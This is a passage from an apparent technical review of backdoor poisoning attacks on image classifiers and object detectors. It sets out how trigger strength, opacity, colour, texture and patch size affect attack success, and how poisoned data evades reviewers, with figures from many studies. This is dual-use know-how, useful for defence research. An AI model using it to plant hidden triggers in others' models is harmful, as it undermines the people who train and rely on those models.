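Here v is a unit vector and s is the trigger strength. The attacker shifts a source-class image by s along v and gives it the target label. The poisoning rate r is the share of source-class images that the attacker shifts and relabels. With two classes of equal size, r is twice the poisoned share of all images. The direction v is at right angles to μ, so responding to it does not help a clean model classify images. For simplicity, we assume that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so s is measured in standard deviations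 of the noise.

The model is a single "quadratic neuron", which computes a score:

f(x) = w·x + ½β(u·x)² + b

A positive score means the source class, and a negative score means the target class. The first term is a weighted sum of the input values, with weights w. The second is β times the square of how far x lies along a direction u. The constant b shifts the score. Training sets w, β and b to minimise the squared difference between scores and labels.

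Seddik and Seddik compare a model with fixed features to one that learns its features. With fixed features, training adjusts only how the model weighs quantities it already computes, and the squared term is absent. When the model learns its features, u turns towards whatever direction is useful. Most modern networks learn their features, but earlier estimates of what an attack requires assumed fixed ones.

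With fixed features, the argument has three steps:

1. Clean images have an average position of 0 along v, and poisoned ones an average of s. The weight that training assigns to this direction depends on how strongly position and label go together over the whole training set. Only the poisoned images contribute, so the weight is proportional to r × s.
2. A triggered test image lies s units along v. Its score therefore falls by s times the weight, or in proportion to r × s².
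3. To change the answer, the score has to fall by a fixed amount. So r × s² must reach a fixed value, and the required s is proportional to r^(−1/2).

If the model learns its features, u turns towards v and the squared term becomes a trigger detector:

1. The squared position along v is about 1 for a clean image, because of the noise, and about s² for a triggered one. A trigger of 5 noise units thus stands out by a factor of about 25.
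2. The coefficient β depends on how strongly the squared position and the label go together, so it is proportional to r × s².
3. On a triggered test image, the squared term multiplies β by another s², which lowers the score in proportion to r × s⁴.
4. Now r × s⁴ must reach a fixed value, and the required s is proportional to r^(−1/4).

In the second case, the trigger's strength is raised to the fourth power because the detector squares it twice, once when training sets the detector's coefficient and again when the trigger reappears. A frozen feature does not give this advantage because a random direction almost never lines up with the trigger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically overlap by about 2%.

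### What happens with 100 times fewer poisoned images

If the attacker poisons one hundredth as many images, the trigger must be 100^(1/2) = 10 times stronger for a model with fixed features, and 100^(1/4), or about 3.2, times stronger for a model that learns features.

The formulas also give absolute values. Take two classes that a clean model separates with 93% accuracy, and an attacker who wants a success rate of 90%. In noise units, the required strengths are approximately:

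| Share of the source class poisoned | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

An auditor who assumed fixed features would overestimate how strong a trigger must be by a factor of about 4 in the first row and 13 in the second. Seddik and Seddik also conclude that audits based on linear models can miss weak triggers that still work.

The l2 size of a uniform patch grows with the square root of its area. If s scales the same way, an attacker who keeps opacity and contrast fixed would need 100 times the area in the first regime and 10 times the area in the second. This is an extrapolation, because the theory does not cover patches.

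Feature learning doesn't raise the ceiling on the attack's success rate, which is 98.5% in both regimes in this example, however strong the trigger. Average clean accuracy barely changes in either regime, because the target class gains almost exactly as much accuracy as the source class loses. In this example, each shift is about 0.3 percentage points when 1% of the source class is poisoned. In the traffic-sign networks, however, the target class lost the most accuracy, so the theory doesn't fully explain how poisoning affects clean images.

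### Tests on image data, and their limits

Seddik and Seddik tested the two power laws on pairs of classes from three datasets: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They varied r from 1% to 36% of the source class and found the trigger strengths needed for success rates of 60% and 90%. On all three datasets, the required strength scaled roughly as r^(−1/2) for the linear model and as r^(−1/4) for the quadratic neuron.

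This agreement is limited evidence because Seddik and Seddik ran these tests on artificial data instead of the images. They measured the average and spread of each image class, then drew 10,000 points from Gaussian distributions with the same values. The tests therefore confirm the formulas for realistic averages and spreads, but they don't check the assumption that the images follow Gaussian distributions. In a separate comparison, a neural network that learned its features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate than the same network with frozen features. This supports the direction of the effect but not the exact exponents.

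Some of the reported success rates differ widely between the two models. With 1% of the source class poisoned and a strength of 1, the success rate on MNIST was 97% for the feature-learning model and 15% for the linear one. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 53% and 33%. The theory predicts that the models will be equally accurate on clean data, but on clean MNIST data the feature-learning model was 97% accurate and the linear one 85%, so they differed in more than their response to the trigger.

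The theory differs from a masked patch in several other ways. Its trigger is additive, so it shifts every image by the same amount, which a blend does not. In the tests, v was the direction in which the images of a class vary most. Such a direction usually involves pixels all over the image, so it resembles a faint overlay more than a local patch. The theory also assumes unlimited training data and sets u to its ideal direction in advance. Setting u in advance seems fairly safe, because when Seddik and Seddik let training find u in one example, its overlap with the ideal direction was between 64% and 95%.

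The theory also doesn't fully explain the language-model result that motivated it. If a training set grows 100-fold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, r falls to a hundredth, and the theory still predicts that the trigger must be 3.2 times stronger, but the attack did not become harder in the language-model experiments.

### The direction of the trigger

When the noise differs between directions, the trigger's effect depends on its size relative to the natural variation along v. A shift of 5 stands out where clean images vary by 1 but disappears where they vary by 20. Seddik and Seddik write that triggers along high-variation directions can be weaker, but their formula implies the opposite, because the required strength rises in proportion to the natural variation. Their tests therefore used the direction that requires the strongest trigger.

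Other theoretical work agrees with the formula. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) concludes that the best direction for a trigger of a given size is the one in which the density of clean data falls off most. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves for linear models with a squared loss that the most effective direction is the one in which clean data vary least, and reports the same tendency in a ResNet-18. The dark corner of MNIST images is an extreme case because its pixels do not vary at all in clean images, which may be why a single pixel was enough there.

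Flynn and colleagues also found that a stronger trigger in the training images can weaken the attack. They fixed the trigger's strength at test time, as if the attacker could only use a sticker of a certain size, and varied its strength in training. As the training trigger got stronger, the success rate rose and then fell. When the training trigger is very strong, the model needs only a small weight to fit the poisoned images, and that weight has little effect on the weaker trigger at test time. In Seddik and Seddik, the test trigger grows along with the training trigger, which makes up for the smaller weight, so the attack doesn't weaken.

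The peak also appeared in a ResNet-18 trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, with a 2-by-2-pixel trigger in a corner and 5% of all training images poisoned. Clean accuracy rose with the trigger's strength in training, as expected if a conspicuous trigger makes it easier for the model to link the wrong labels to the trigger. Chen and colleagues used faint glasses in training and real ones at test time, which may therefore have had an advantage besides avoiding notice, although they did not test this.

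### A race between the patch and the object

Li and Liu analysed a model closer to a real image network and a trigger closer to a real patch. They divide each image into non-overlapping regions. One region contains one of K possible features, such as a wing or a beak, that identifies the class, and the others contain noise. The trigger completely replaces a background region, as an opaque patch does in the mask equation. The network has two layers, and training adjusts the filters in the first.

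In one account, the trigger competes with the class features during training. Each feature appears in 1/K of the images, and the trigger appears in a fraction r of all images. If K is 20, a patch on 5% of the images is as common as any single feature. When a class is more varied, fewer images share each feature, so a weaker trigger can compete.

The network learns a stronger trigger faster for two reasons. The filters start out random, and their initial response to the trigger is proportional to its strength, s. The response then grows at a rate proportional to r × s² times the square of its current size, so a larger initial response also grows faster. The time needed to learn the trigger is therefore proportional to 1/(r × s³). For a class feature of strength 1, the time is proportional to K, so the network learns the trigger first if r × K × s³ is well above 1.

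This informal argument would make the required strength proportional to r^(−1/3). The full theorem, which also allows for noise, has the stricter condition that r × K × s² must be large, which makes the strength proportional to r^(−1/2). This condition is enough for the attack to succeed, but a weaker trigger might succeed too. Seddik and Seddik instead calculate the smallest strength that works, in a different and simpler model, so the two results need not conflict even though Li and Liu's network learns its features.

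Li and Liu also trained ordinary networks on real images, using two classes at a time. On airplanes and birds from CIFAR-10, a BadNets patch reached a success rate above 95% with the following shares of all training images:

| Training images | Lowest successful poisoning rate | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4% | 80 |
| 4,000 | 3% | 120 |
| 6,000 | 3% | 180 |
| 8,000 | 2% | 160 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 |

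The required poisoning rate fell as the training set grew, while the number of poisoned images stayed between 80 and 180. On MNIST the number was between 160 and 200 for sets of 4,000 images or more, though 200 were not enough in a set of 2,000. Tajalli and colleagues' patch succeeded with a similar number, 150 of 50,000 images. So for a patch of fixed strength, the number of poisoned images seems to predict success better than the rate does, much as in the language-model study. One possible reason is that Li and Liu kept the number of epochs fixed, so with the same number of poisoned images, the network trained on the trigger the same number of times. A theory that assumes unlimited data cannot capture this dependence on the number of images.

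Their experiments also allow a rough check of the trade between rate and strength, because they varied the opacity of the patch with the training set fixed at 6,000 images. These are the lowest rates, among those tested up to 10%, that gave a success rate above 95%:

| Opacity | MNIST, BadNets patch | MNIST, patches in four corners | CIFAR-10, BadNets patch | CIFAR-10, patches in four corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
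| 1 | 4% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.25 | none | 9% | none | 5% |

As both theories predict, a fainter patch needs more poisoned images, but the predicted exponents fit less well. With patches in four corners on CIFAR-10, cutting the poisoning rate from 5% to 2% requires raising the opacity from 0.25 to 0.5, a factor of 2. The r^(−1/2) law predicts a factor of 1.6. The r^(−1/4) law predicts 1.3, so it fits worse even though the network learns its features. The steps between tested values are too coarse to fit an exponent, and 2% of 6,000 is only 120 images, close to the minimum count at full opacity. The r^(−1/4) law may apply to larger training sets, but these runs provide no evidence for it.

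## Opacity, colour and texture of the pattern

Li and Liu gave their patches the same opacity in training and at test time, but an attacker can choose the two separately. In face recognition experiments, Chen and colleagues measured what happens when the two differ.

### The face-recognition experiments

The images came from the YouTube Aligned Face dataset, a collection of faces cropped from video frames. After dropping people with fewer than 100 images, Chen and colleagues had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They made the poisoned images from faces outside the training set, to simulate an attacker who has never seen the victim's data. Each poisoned image showed someone else but was labelled as the target person.

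They attacked two models, DeepID and VGG-Face. DeepID has nine layers. They trained it from scratch, and without poisoning it recognised 97.83% of test faces. VGG-Face has 38 layers, but the first 37 were already trained on clean images of other people, so the poisoned images could affect only the last layer. The results below are for DeepID unless stated otherwise.

A set of 57 poisoned images is less than 0.01% of the 600,000 in the dataset, but roughly a tenth of an average target class, which has only about 470 images. The test for success was stricter than usual, because a triggered image counted only if the model gave the target person a probability above 0.85.

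The smallest attack used five poisoned images. Chen and colleagues added slight random noise to five copies of one photograph and labelled them as a different person. In all ten repetitions, the model then gave the wrong name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies of it. In the mask equation, this resembles a pattern that covers the whole image at α = 1. The attack works only with the face in that photograph, whereas a blended pattern works on any face.

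### A cartoon and a noise pattern over the whole image

For the blended attacks, the pattern was either a Hello Kitty cartoon or an image of random noise. These are the success rates for each number of poisoned images:

| Pattern | Opacity in training | Opacity in use | 115 images | 230 images | 577 images | 1,154 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 0.1 | 37.3% | 48.0% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
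| Cartoon | 0.02 | 0.2 | 83.0% | 91.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Cartoon | 0.05 | 0.1 | 24.2% | 58.7% | 83.7% | 94.2% |
| Cartoon | 0.05 | 0.2 | 75.4% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.4% | 8.7% | 28.0% | 44.9% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.2 | 38.5% | 53.8% | 85.9% | 95.6% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.5 | 68.9% | 96.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8% | 5.1% | 6.8% | 14.2% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.7% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 93.2% |
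| Noise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100% |

In every row, the trigger worked more often with more poisoned training images and with higher opacity at test time. The effect of test-time opacity was very large. For the model trained on 1,154 images with noise at opacity 0.2, the trigger worked 14.2% of the time at opacity 0.1 and every time at 0.5, without any retraining.

The cartoon pattern worked at a training opacity of 0.02, which changes a pixel by at most 5 steps out of 255. The noise pattern needed more opacity but was harder to see. At 0.2, the cartoon is plainly visible as a watermark, while Chen and colleagues still found the noise hard to notice.

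Clean accuracy stayed above 97% with up to 577 poisoned images. It was lowest, at 95.6%, with 1,154 poisoned images and the cartoon at 0.02. In all eight comparisons between a fainter and a stronger training mark, clean accuracy was slightly higher with the stronger mark, as the theory of Flynn and colleagues predicts.

### Glasses that are faint in training and opaque in use

Chen and colleagues tested two designs of glasses, purple sunglasses and black-framed reading glasses, each in three sizes. When they pasted the medium size of either design at full opacity in both training and use, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of about 90%.

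They then lowered the training opacity to 0.2, at which the glasses are hard to make out, and kept the glasses opaque in use. With medium purple sunglasses, 57 images were still enough for a success rate above 90%. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the small or the large sunglasses also reached this level.)

The black frames did much worse. The large pair reached only 7.25% with 57 images, and the medium pair 22.13% with 115. They needed about ten times as many poisoned images as the sunglasses, although every design and size passed 90% with 577 images. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses work better because they cover more of the face. Colour may matter too, since a black frame at opacity 0.2 hardly changes eyebrows or shadows that are already dark. The two designs differ in both coverage and colour, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

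Faintness in training thus cost the attacker little with the sunglasses and a great deal with the black frames.

Starting from clean, fixed layers changed which patterns worked best. The noise pattern reached a 99.86% success rate on VGG-Face with 11 images, a tenth of the number needed for a similar result on DeepID. The cartoon, trained at an opacity of 0.05 and used at 0.2, needed 1,154 images to reach 92.7%. Medium sunglasses needed 230 images for 93.1% if they were opaque in training, and 1,154 for 95.1% if they were faint. The ranking may have changed because training the last layer alone cannot create a new detector for the pattern, so the attack depends on how strongly the existing layers already react to it. Abad and colleagues, in a 2023 comparison of trigger types, found that backdoors are generally easier to plant when the victim trains from scratch, but the noise result is an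 exception.

### Why a stronger mark works on a model trained on a faint one

A blended trigger changes a given image in proportion to the trigger's opacity. Glasses at α = 1 change each pixel five times as much as the same glasses at α = 0.2, and in the same direction. If a model has learned to lower its score for the true class in response to the small change, the large change lowers it further.

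Flynn and colleagues give a formula for this in linear models:

success rate = Φ((s × t − c) / σ)

Here s is the strength of the trigger when it is used, t is the model's learned response per unit of trigger strength, c is how strongly the image's real content favours the correct class, and σ is the spread of scores across images. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. After training, t, c and σ are fixed, and the attacker can change only s.

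Suppose that, in a linear model, an image's real content shifts the score 2σ away from the target class and a faint mark shifts it 1.2σ towards that class. The attack's success rate is then Φ(−0.8), or 21%. At five times the opacity, the mark shifts the score by 6σ, and the success rate rises to Φ(4), or more than 99.99%. A deep network isn't linear, but its filters compute weighted sums of pixels, so a filter that matches a pattern gives a higher output when the pattern has more contrast.

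Turner and colleagues found almost the same jump in their clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. They trained with a faint corner pattern that changed pixel values by 16 out of 255, then tested with both that pattern and the fully visible black-and-white one. Wherever the faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, the fully visible one succeeded essentially every time.

A faint training mark must still be strong enough for the model to learn. When Turner and colleagues poisoned 75 pictures of dogs, or 1.5% of that class, the attack worked with the opaque pattern but not with the fainter versions. With 300 pictures, or 6% of the class, it worked even at 16 steps. The success rate rose steadily up to 64 steps, then stayed about the same up to full opacity.

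The table of blended results also partly supports Flynn and colleagues' finding that too strong a training mark can weaken an attack. When the attacker used the noise at 0.1, models trained at 0.1 beat models trained at 0.2 for every number of poisoned images, by 44.9% to 14.2% at the largest. When the attacker used it at 0.5, training at 0.2 was at least as good. So the best training opacity depends on how strong the mark will be in use. The cartoon results show no clear pattern, and for the black-framed glasses, training at full opacity was clearly better.

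A whole-image pattern at α = 1 completely replaces the original image. Chen and colleagues gave their poisoned models the cartoon and the noise pattern on their own, and the models always returned the target person. All triggered images are identical at full opacity, so the success rate in any one run can only be 0% or 100%. Truong and colleagues got 0% in one such run, which they attribute partly to noise in training.

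### What someone who sees only the training data can miss

Sunglasses might still activate a backdoor even if a reviewer finds nothing that looks like them in the training images. If the reviewer does find a suspicious faint mark, copying it from a training image and trying it on the finished model can understate the danger. A success rate of 20% might look like a weak or failed attack, while the attacker plans to use the same mark at full opacity. A fair test would therefore use the suspected pattern at full opacity.

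Sampling the data at random does not help much. With 57 poisoned images among 600,000, a reviewer who looks at 1,000 random images has about a 9% chance of seeing any of them. Truong and colleagues found that the most effective opacities were clearly visible to people, but that such an attack might still go unnoticed in a dataset too large for anyone to inspect more than a fraction of it.

Inspecting the images one class at a time would work better against attacks of this type. Faint glasses are hard to see, but the poisoned images still carry the wrong name, so about one in ten of the pictures labelled as the target person would show somebody else. Simple statistics did less well in tests by Chen and colleagues. Counting the images per person revealed little because the counts already varied widely. A filter that discarded the 5% of images furthest from the average image removed none of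 the poisoned ones, whether the trigger was a single photograph or faint glasses.

### Real glasses and other everyday objects

Chen and colleagues also tested real glasses. They photographed five friends from five angles, in black sunglasses and again in red-framed reading glasses. For each person and each pair of glasses, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four people and up to 180 edited images in which the glasses had an opacity of 0.2, then tested the model on the five photographs of the person left out. The edited images alone were not enough for the attack to work.

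With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned images gave a 100% success rate for two of the five people, but the rate for the other three stayed below 100% even with 200. The reading glasses were less effective. With 80 poisoned images, every person reached at least 20%, or one of their five photographs. Some photographs taken from extreme angles, which showed little more than the side of the glasses, also activated the backdoor. The rates are coarse because there were so few photographs, but they show that a model can connect an edited picture of glasses with real glasses. Results on VGG-Face were similar overall and better for one person. Training with opaque glasses instead of faint ones gave higher success rates on both models.

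The 20 real photographs in the training set show the glasses at full opacity, so this attack does not depend on hiding them. A reviewer would see people wearing glasses, which is normal in a collection of faces.

Researchers have used other ordinary objects in the same way. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) mentions a T-shirt and a basketball as triggers in earlier attacks on object detectors, models that locate and label the objects in a picture. The yellow Post-it note in BadNets is another example.

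Using everyday objects as triggers is risky for the attacker because other people own them too. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, wearing the wrong glasses never activated the backdoor, even without the 0.85 threshold. But the attacker's glasses were ordinary products, so anyone who bought the same pair could activate the backdoor by accident and expose it.

### Contrast with the background

Because the change that a pattern makes depends on the image beneath it, texture matters. The figures below are the average change per pixel for three patterns at full opacity over a uniform grey background:

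| Background value | White square | Half black, half white | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (dark) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 (light) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The black-and-white pattern changes every uniform background by the same average amount, whereas the white square almost disappears on a light background. Noise with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 never disappears, but it changes a mid-grey background only half as much as the black-and-white pattern does.

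When a network, or a program that shrinks the image, averages neighbouring pixels, it leaves plain areas unchanged but weakens random noise, because the high and low values partly cancel. Averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels halves the variation in the noise. This may be why DeepID, which works on images of only 47 by 55 pixels, needed a higher opacity to learn the noise than the cartoon. People also see large shapes more easily than fine grain, which would explain why the cartoon was easier to notice as well as easier to learn.

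A trigger pattern needs almost no contrast to work on very plain images. In *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) brightened a regular grid of pixels in images of handwritten digits by one step out of 255. Ten poisoned images gave a success rate of nearly 100%, which they attribute to the digits' simple shapes and clean backgrounds.

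### Colour tests on two object detectors

The contrast argument suggests that a red square should work badly on a red traffic sign. Dunnett and colleagues tested this with two object detectors, FCOS and DINO, on photographs of traffic signs. Their standard trigger was a blue square about a tenth as wide as the sign's shorter side. They repeated the attack with green, multi-coloured, red and yellow squares, choosing the last two because they often blend into the signs.

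They ran two attacks. In one, the detector was to give a sign with the square the wrong label, and in the other it was to miss the sign altogether. These are the success rates:

| Square | Wrong label, FCOS | Wrong label, DINO | Sign missed, FCOS | Sign missed, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 93.1% | 90.4% | 83.7% | 92.3% |
| Green | 98.2% | 97.3% | 96.3% | 99.4% |
| Red | 97.2% | 96.4% | 93.0% | 97.6% |
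| Yellow | 97.5% | 95.4% | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Multi-coloured | 97.2% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 96.0% |

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that the appearance of the square hardly matters. The rates for the four alternatives to blue lie within about six points of each other. But blue came last in every column, by as much as 12.6 points, while the colours that should blend in did better. So colour may have some effect, though not the one contrast alone would predict.

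They point out one exception, in accuracy on clean images, which they measured by mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects correctly. In the wrong-label attack, DINO scored 49.3 with the multi-coloured square and 53.5 with the blue one. They suspect that a detailed pattern loses too much resolution in such a small square, which makes it harder to learn. In the attack that made signs disappear, the score was 51.6 with both the multi-coloured square and the red one, so the exception rests on a single comparison.

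These results may not carry over to an attacker who can only contribute images. Dunnett and colleagues assume the attacker controls training, add a loss term that penalises the detector for recognising a sign with the square on it, and poison half of the training images in their main experiments. Under those conditions, a model might learn a trigger of any colour. If only 57 of 600,000 training images were poisoned, a difference in contrast could matter much more.

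The blue square was also tested on photographs of real signs with a physical square attached. For FCOS, trained with squares at random positions, the success rate fell from 93.1% to 80.6% in the wrong-label attack and from 83.7% to 62.3% in the other attack. No other colours were tested in photographs, and they might shift in different ways under different light.

### Patterns computed to be faint

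The cartoon, the noise and the squares are all patterns that someone picked by hand. An attacker can instead compute a pattern that a model will learn easily even when it is very faint, but this requires more access.

Liao and colleagues compared the two approaches on German traffic signs, with no pixel changing by more than 10 steps out of 255. The hand-made pattern brightened one pixel in every block of 2 by 2. The computed pattern pushed images of one class, such as "no entry", towards the boundary of another, such as "ahead only". To compute it, the attacker needs a substitute model for the same task and some example images, but not the victim's own model. The success rates below are averages over five pairs of signs:

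| Poisoned images | Attacker has the training data? | Hand-made grid | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Yes | 88.2% | 97.6% |
| 10,000 | No | 50.9% | 91.6% |
| 4,000 | Yes | 72.1% | 94.8% |
| 4,000 | No | 22.0% | 88.1% |

The 10,000 images are between 4% and 5% of all training images. The computed pattern did better in every row, and its lead was largest when the attacker had few images and no access to the training data. Part of its advantage comes from exploiting a weakness that models for this task already share, as an adversarial example does, so the model has less to learn during training.

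The advantage did not appear on CIFAR-10, where the attacker poisoned updates to an existing model and knew its training data. Both patterns succeeded more than 98% of the time. When Liao and colleagues blurred the test images, the computed pattern's success rate fell by 34.6%, while the grid's hardly changed. This may be because the grid only brightens pixels, so blurring spreads it into a slight overall brightening, whereas the computed pattern both brightens and darkens pixels, so blurring partly cancels it out. Blurring reduced the model's accuracy on clean images by only about 1%.

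In *LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues train the trigger and the classifier together. A second network generates a slightly different change for each image, and the classifier learns to respond to these changes. They limited the change to 0.005 per pixel, which is at most one step out of 255 once the image is saved in an ordinary file. The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images in four datasets, with no real loss of accuracy on clean images. People who knew how the attack worked did no better than chance at identifying the triggered images.

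LIRA requires full access to the victim's model and its training, after which the attacker hands over the finished classifier. Someone who can only add pictures to a dataset cannot carry out this attack. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, leaves LIRA out of its comparison because LIRA uses a special training procedure. The attacker also has to run the second network on every image, and a change of one step is unlikely to survive being printed and photographed.

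Nobody else reviews the training images in this case, so the pattern's faintness is useful only if someone looks at the images given to the finished model.

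## Size, position and shape of the mask

The mask, m, determines which pixels a trigger changes. An attacker can vary it while keeping the pattern and opacity fixed, for example by widening a red square or moving it from a corner to the centre. Most experiments on the mask use opaque squares, so α is 1 and the width of the square determines the size of the mask.

### From one pixel to the whole image

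In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested the full range of sizes on networks that drive a car in a video game. These networks learn by behavioural cloning, or copying an expert's recorded actions. Driving becomes a classification task in which the network receives a 96-by-96-pixel frame and picks one of five actions, such as "turn left" or "gas".

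Kalra and colleagues put a red square in the top left corner of 5% of the frames labelled "gas", or 2.31% of all frames, and left every label unchanged. They then measured how often the network chose "gas" when the square was present. A network without a backdoor did so 31% of the time in one experiment and 22% in another, since "gas" is often the right action.

Kalra and colleagues trained five networks for each size of square. Control over the network rose quickly with size and levelled off at around 5 by 5 pixels, which is 0.27% of the frame. Even a 96 by 96 square, which makes the mask 1 everywhere and a poisoned frame plain red, gave no more control. When they repeated the test with 20% of the "gas" frames poisoned, control again levelled off at a width of 5 to 10 pixels, so the plateau was not a side effect of the first test's low poisoning rate.

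The early layers may already be able to separate a red square of 5 by 5 pixels from everything else. The network's filters are 3 by 3 pixels, so a 3 by 3 square fills a filter completely at only one position, while a 5 by 5 square does so at nine. Making the square larger than that adds little useful information.

The average game score hardly changed with the size of the patch. It was slightly higher with squares of 5 to 25 pixels, and Kalra and colleagues attribute this to the patch making the network choose "gas" more readily. But networks trained without a patch averaged 841 in one experiment and 861 in another, so small differences in score are weak evidence.

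The task probably explains why this clean-label attack worked easily while Turner and colleagues' mostly failed. A frame where the expert accelerated can look much like one where the expert did nothing, so a patch that always appears with the label "gas" is more useful to the network during training than a patch on a recognisable bird.

### Red patches and noise patches

Kalra and colleagues also compared the red square with a square of random noise. Each was 3 by 3 pixels and appeared in 5% of the "gas" frames. The red square made the network choose "gas" 96% of the time, and the noise did so 80% of the time. They generated the noise once and used the same values in every frame, because new noise each time would have left no fixed pattern to learn.

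The noise values had an average of 127 and a standard deviation of 30 on the 0 to 255 scale, so most were close to mid-grey. On a 0 to 1 scale, this noise changes each value of a mid-grey background by about 0.09 on average, compared with 0.5 for pure red. The noise patch therefore has much lower contrast than the red patch, even though both use the same mask.

Enlarging the noise patch did not make it as effective as the red square. A noise patch about 13 pixels wide would have the same l2 norm as the 3-pixel red square over mid-grey. But with 5% of the "gas" frames poisoned, the noise patch's rate of control also levelled off at a small size, and it was lower and more variable than the red square's. Poisoning 20% of the "gas" frames raised the rate above 90%.

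### Does size matter more than the poisoning rate?

Kalra and colleagues conclude that the share of poisoned frames may matter more than the size of the patch. Abad and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their 2023 comparison of triggers, for which they trained more than 10,000 image classifiers. They used squares 4%, 6% or 8% as wide as the image and poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training images. The largest square has four times the area of the smallest, and the highest poisoning rate is four times the lowest, so the two ranges are fairly comparable.

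Size often decided whether the attack worked. With 1% of CIFAR-10 images poisoned and a black square in the bottom right corner, widening the square from 6% to 8% of the image raised the success rate on ResNet-152 from 40% to more than 90%. On AlexNet, an older network, white squares of 4% and 6% on handwritten digits had a success rate of about 10%, which with ten classes means the backdoor had no effect. At 8%, the success rate reached as much as 80%. The poisoning rate could make a large difference with the smallest squares but hardly any with the largest.

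Neither resolution nor poisoning rate explains the disagreement. Five pixels are 5.2% of the width of a driving frame, and squares of 4% to 6% often failed in Abad and colleagues' experiments. The poisoning rate of 2.31% of all frames is only slightly above 2%, the highest rate they used.

The likelier cause is how the networks were trained. Abad and colleagues started from networks pretrained on other photographs and kept most layers fixed, whereas Kalra and colleagues trained every layer on the poisoned data. When most layers are fixed, the patch has to be large enough for the existing filters to respond to it, but a much smaller patch is enough when every layer can change. Most of the sizes that Kalra and colleagues tested were therefore well above the minimum, where a larger patch doesn't help, while those that Abad and colleagues tested were close to it.

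The theory of Seddik and Seddik only partly fits these results. For fixed features, its condition depends on r × s². If s grows with the square root of the patch's area, quadrupling the area should help exactly as much as quadrupling the number of poisoned images, but Abad and colleagues found that area helped more. This may be because the theory's fixed features are simple weighted sums, while a real network may barely respond to a patch below a certain size.

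### Size relative to an object

In object detection, the patch usually sits on one object, so its size relative to that object is more informative than its share of the whole picture. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) studies detectors that look for any kind of object a user names. In its scenario, a customer pays someone to adapt such a detector to a small set of images, and that person adds a backdoor.

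The attacker trains a small number of extra inputs, called prompts, for the detector's text part, its image part or both, without changing the detector's own weights. The patch goes in the centre of the object. Raj and Arora tested three patch sizes on photographs of vehicles, in one attack meant to make the detector label any vehicle other than a bus as "bus" when it has the patch, and another meant to make it miss a bus with the patch.

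| Prompts | Patch width, as share of object | Other vehicles labelled "bus" | Average precision on buses with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 50% | 43% | 15.9 |
| Text only | 10% | 13% | 81.2 |
| Text only | 5% | 6% | 82.3 |
| Image only | 50% | 76% | 0.6 |
| Image only | 10% | 66% | 2.4 |
| Image only | 5% | 62% | 7.2 |
| Text and image | 50% | 90% | 2.3 |
| Text and image | 10% | 75% | 4.3 |
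| Text and image | 5% | 75% | 5.9 |

For the disappearance attack, lower precision means a stronger attack. Without the patch, precision on buses was between 81 and 83 in every case.

Shrinking the patch from 50% to 5% of the object's width cuts its area to a hundredth. When the attacker trained both kinds of prompt, this reduction lowered the rate of wrong labels from 90% to 75% and barely affected disappearance. When the attacker trained only the text prompts, both attacks collapsed. Training the text prompts doesn't change the image part of the detector, so it cannot make that part more sensitive to a small patch. Even the text-only result at 50% may not be entirely due to a backdoor, because a patch of that size covers a quarter of the bus and could make a detector without a backdoor miss it too.

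The disappearance attack's success rate was 100% in all nine rows, so it would not have shown any of this. Raj and Arora warn that a detector can reach 100% by suppressing the target class whether or not the patch is present.

Raj and Arora trained the pattern together with the prompts in these tests rather than keeping it fixed. A pattern trained for a small patch may make up for some of the lost area, so size might matter more for a plain square.

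They also found that a patch should not be much smaller in use than in training. With both kinds of prompt, the wrong-label attack succeeded 66% of the time when the patch was 20% of the object's width in training and 10% in testing, compared with 75% when it was 10% in both. Chen and colleagues had benefited from a mismatch in the other direction, with glasses that were faint in training and opaque in use.

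### Pixels, percentages and resizing

A width in pixels has little meaning without the size of the image. The same patch of 3 by 3 pixels covers very different shares of the images used in these experiments:

| Image width | Share of width | Share of area |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 9.4% | 0.88% |
| 96 pixels | 3.1% | 0.10% |
| 224 pixels | 1.3% | 0.02% |

Giving a trigger's size as a percentage of the image width can be misleading, because many experiments use resized images. Abad and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 128 pixels wide. A square trigger 8% as wide as the image is about 10 pixels wide at the enlarged size, but would be less than 3 pixels wide on the original.

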